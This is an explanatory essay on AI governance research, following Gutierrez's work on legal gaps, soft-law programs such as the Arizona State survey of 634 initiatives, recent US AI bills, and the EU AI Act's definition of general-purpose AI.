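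The bills of 2026 have mostly followed LawAI's prediction. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would write existing federal AI programs into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

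Senators discussed a stronger bill in September. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

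Democrats then proposed their own plans. On one day in October, a House member released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, and the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The party won control of both chambers in November and takes over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that a federal standard is now possible but that the patchwork of state laws will probably continue.

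SB 53 is the most relevant of these developments to Gutierrez's claim. Courts couldn't have found a duty to publish plans for catastrophic risks by interpreting an older statute, so California had to create one. The law looks like a response to a novelty gap, which a review with no general AI in its sample would have been unlikely to find. It counts against the idea that clarifying and amending old rules would be nearly enough, though it doesn't prove that the gap was serious, since legislators can act on a mistaken fear.

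The same developments fit better with what Gutierrez said about agencies. Lawmakers who wanted new duties for AI developers have so far usually relied on existing institutions to enforce them. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The Senate negotiators turned to the commerce secretary. New York's new office is only a partial exception, because it belongs to an existing department.

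Much of the remaining evidence is about politics. The 99–1 vote doesn't show that existing law is inadequate, because a senator could think it adequate and still object to Congress overriding the states. The stalled Senate bill doesn't show that the country can do without such a law. A change of majority in Congress doesn't affect how well existing rules fit AI.

Preemption could still affect how many of the gaps close, since 30 of the 50 concern state government. The House version of the 2025 moratorium made an exception for state laws that remove legal obstacles to AI. Colorado could therefore have closed an over-inclusion gap, the rarest type, by exempting a drunk passenger in a driverless car from its vehicular homicide law. But the moratorium could have barred states for ten years from closing under-inclusion gaps by writing special requirements for AI.

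## How did the dissertation lead to his work on soft law?

Gutierrez did not propose a fix for any of the 50 gaps, but he sorted the ways a government can respond to a new technology into proactive, reactive and limited action. He placed soft law, the subject of his next research project, mainly under limited action.

A government acts proactively when it makes rules before a technology has done much harm. Congress did this in 2008 when it passed a law against genetic discrimination. There were few documented cases of insurers or employers misusing genetic tests, but Congress worried that people would avoid useful tests out of fear. A government acts reactively when it waits for the harm before making rules. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 100 Americans, many of them children, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug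 was safe before selling it.

Limited action means holding back from binding rules. Soft law counts as limited action because it consists of expectations that government can't directly enforce, such as codes of conduct and industry standards. In 2017, for instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked companies testing automated cars to publish assessments of their own safety, with no penalty for companies that didn't.

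Choosing among these responses is hard because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. For example, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for the toxic gases used in refrigerators. Chemists worked out only in 1974 that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer, and by then they were in air conditioners and spray cans worldwide. Governments took until 1987 to agree on a treaty limiting them.

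Soft law offers a partial way out, since an agency can issue guidelines while it is still learning and revise them easily. In his fifth chapter, Gutierrez called soft law a possible bridge between no regulation and hard law, or enforceable rules. The road safety agency's record fits that description fairly well, since it issued voluntary guidance in 2017 and began requiring crash reports in 2021. But soft law helps mostly with the early half of the dilemma. Once companies earn large profits from an established product, they have more reason to resist restraint, and government can't force them to follow a voluntary rule.

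Gutierrez also saw a loss of accountability when governments leave rules to private bodies. Voters can remove legislators, and federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments on it. A trade association that writes a code of conduct faces neither constraint, and its members may profit from a weak code. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), call this a "democratic deficit" when industry bodies write technical standards. How much a hiring algorithm may disadvantage one group, for example, is a political question even if engineers write the standard. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services companies would have to buy. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such regulators might well oversee.

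### The project at Arizona State

After the dissertation, Gutierrez went to Arizona State University's law college, which described him as the AI fellow of its Center for Law, Science and Innovation. The dissertation cites *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the center's director, Gary Marchant. Marchant expected soft law to fill the governance gap for AI at least in the short term, though he called such measures inherently imperfect because government can't directly enforce them.

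Gutierrez said in a July 2021 interview that the project came out of an initiative Marchant had begun about two years earlier (Carnegie Council, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA*, 2021). That puts its origin in 2019, before Gutierrez submitted the dissertation, so the dissertation did not start it. The first workshop met in Washington on January 9, 2020 (Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, 2021). The dissertation's discussion of soft law probably made him a natural recruit, but that is an inference from the shared subject and the citation. In the interview, he credited only Marchant's initiative.

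The work was funded by the Charles Koch Foundation, which has long supported groups that favor limited government and so might welcome an alternative to regulation. But the project's best-known finding is unfavorable to soft law, since most of the programs examined had no visible way to enforce compliance.

### What the 634 programs had in common

Gutierrez and Marchant published their survey in 2021 as *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In their summary for Brookings, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they describe it as a scoping review, which maps what exists on a subject. They included a program if it met their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by the end of 2019. The search favored material in English, though they used Google Translate for some of the rest.

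The Arizona State team found 634 programs. According to *Soft law 2.0*, its account for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the team labelled them using 14 variables, such as the type of program and who created it, and 93 themes and sub-themes for the content of the text. Only 20 of the programs dated from before 2015. More than half (344) were recommendations or strategies, 158 were statements of principle, 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or other voluntary programs. The definition was broad enough to include both government AI strategies and technical standards that engineers can test products against.

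Governments alone created 36 percent of the programs, which is a surprisingly large share if soft law means industry regulating itself. *Soft law 2.0* also breaks down who led the programs in the places that produced the most:

| Who led the program | United States | Europe | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Private sector alone | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Nonprofits alone | 12% | 6% | 8% |
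| Alliances of these | 40% | 41% | 67% |

Gutierrez attributed the contrast between the United States and Europe to Europe's more precautionary approach to regulation and the United States' more hands-off one. The accountability problem he had described in the dissertation is therefore worse when a company writes its own principles than when a European ministry issues guidelines, because the ministry still answers to an elected government.

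About 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The researchers sorted these mechanisms by whether they relied on the organization's own resources (internal) or on outsiders (external), and by whether they were "levers" (actions) or "roles" (people). Levers include training employees (internal) and third-party verification (external). A role could be a "champion" who promotes the program inside a company (internal) or a committee of outside advisers (external).

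The 30 percent figure is an imperfect measure of how many programs are enforced. Gutierrez pointed out that some organizations may have enforcement mechanisms they never published, which would make the figure too low. It could also be too high, since a company can announce an ethics committee and then ignore its advice. The mechanisms also vary widely in strength. An outside auditor who can withhold a certificate has more power over a company than an employee whose job is to remind colleagues about its principles.

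This study reuses much of the dissertation's method. Gutierrez again set criteria for inclusion, which included the distinction between methods and applications of AI, fixed a closing date, labeled each item and counted the labels to find trends. The main improvement is that he no longer worked alone. *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, an extract from the database, lists seven key contributors besides Gutierrez and Marchant. But the counts still give every item the same weight, so the OECD's AI principles, which dozens of governments have endorsed, count as one program, just as one company's guidelines for its own staff do.

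His explanation of why law fails changed more than his method did. The dissertation took its framework from Bennett Moses, who rejected the idea that law is losing a race with technology. In the 2021 interview, Gutierrez relied on a version of that idea called the pacing problem, and said that government "always takes more time than technology to react". Delay is a good argument for soft law, because an organization can adopt soft law quickly. But delay has little to do with many of the 50 gaps. For example, Colorado's drunk-driving statute may cover a passenger in a driverless car because of how legislators worded it, and a faster legislature could have chosen the same words.

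### Why anyone complies

Before the survey, the project had looked at how soft law worked for earlier technologies and found mixed results. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) drew on those cases, and Gutierrez said in the interview that the lesson was about incentives. Organizations follow soft law when they expect binding rules if they don't, when they hope to prevent such rules, or when compliance benefits them in some other way.

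Gutierrez uses video game ratings as an example of soft law that keeps government rules away. After Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board to avoid a labeling system imposed by Congress. It worked largely because the major console makers require a rating and many large stores won't sell a game without one, so a publisher who skips the board loses most of its market. But the ratings replaced hard law, whereas the dissertation described soft law as a bridge to it. A company that backs a voluntary code to prevent legislation has an incentive to keep that code from leading to hard law.

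Marchant described several ways for others to apply pressure where government doesn't. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, as some did with nanotechnology, and leading journals can reject stem cell research that breaks the field's guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't, because breaking the promise may be a deceptive practice. This is the same broad ban that Calo praised for remaining applicable as technology changes, and it supports Gutierrez's view that old law can be interpreted to cover AI. But it also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, since a promise to "value safety" gives the FTC very little to enforce compared with a promise to have an outside laboratory test every model.

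### The prediction that soft law would dominate

Gutierrez and Marchant predicted in 2021 that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. Three years later, the European Union enacted its AI Act, a binding law that covers AI as a whole. Hadfield and Clark describe a wider move toward formal regulation that began around 2020 and became more urgent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The prediction has held up better in the United States. Marchant doubted in the interview that the country would have comprehensive regulation soon, and Congress still hasn't passed any.

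The AI Act is hard law, but it also relies on soft law. It leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign that code in 2025. A company that declines still has to satisfy the act in another way, so companies have self-interested reasons to sign.

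Legal backing is weaker elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls soft law the "hardest working tier" of governance in the places it studied, but only 32 of the recommendations it coded came from a body with the power to enforce them. Standards have meanwhile multiplied. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset by Faveri and Marchant with more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards organizations. The 2021 survey had 60, but the two collections used different rules, so the difference doesn't measure growth. The prediction looks sound if "dominant" means most numerous, but it is much less clear that soft law has done the most to change what developers do.

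The European code of practice is a reasonable test because it has much of what the Arizona State team thought a credible program needs. Hadfield and Clark note that its signatories committed to publish more about how they test their models for public safety risks and how they work with outside evaluators.

The survey counted commitments as a lever, and the AI Act gives companies an incentive to sign. Published details of the tests also let outsiders compare developers. But publishing a bad result doesn't by itself oblige a company to act on it, and a company that describes its tests thoroughly may still have chosen easy ones.

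The code is also weak evidence that soft law works on its own, because a binding act backs it. In a country without such an act, a similar code would have to rely on insurers, reputation or something like the FTC's ban on deception, and a company might lose little by doing the minimum. California's SB 53 avoids that weakness because the developers it covers must report serious safety incidents whether or not they have signed anything.

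### Defining general-purpose AI for the European Union

By October 2022 Gutierrez also listed an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, where his work dealt with hard law. The first draft of the AI Act sorted systems into risk levels largely by their intended purpose. This approach is workable for software that screens job applicants, but it suits language models much less well because they have no single purpose until someone finds a use for them.

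*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining such a system as one that can handle a "range of distinct tasks", either as it stands or after adaptation, including some that its developers didn't deliberately train it to do. An image classifier doesn't qualify even if hospitals, farms and factories all use it, because it performs the same task in each place. GPT-3, an early language model, qualifies because its developers trained it to predict the next word and it could then be adapted to translate or write code. The Future of Life Institute adopted the definition in its own policy work.

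The definition did not specify how many tasks make a range, or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared four approaches to deciding which systems qualify, including counting the tasks a system can do and looking for abilities that emerge without specific training.

The European Parliament's negotiating text of 2023 used similar wording, but the final act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever its developers trained it to do. A model deliberately trained on a thousand tasks, and able to do nothing else, would fall outside Gutierrez's definition but could easily fall inside the act's. A game-playing system that picks up a few games its developers never planned for might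 fall inside his definition but outside the act's. The act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Regulators can check that number more easily than a developer's intentions.

Gutierrez and his co-authors use some of the dissertation's vocabulary in the proposal, though they don't cite the dissertation. They call the EU's early wording "overinclusive" because it would have covered simple image recognition, and they warn of a "regulatory gap" if the law depends on intended purpose. The dissertation dealt mostly with applications, while their definition covers systems whose applications nobody has chosen yet. They wanted European regulators to ensure that these systems are safe in their design and development as well as in their use. On that point Gutierrez had moved close to Arbel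 and colleagues, who were writing about the United States.
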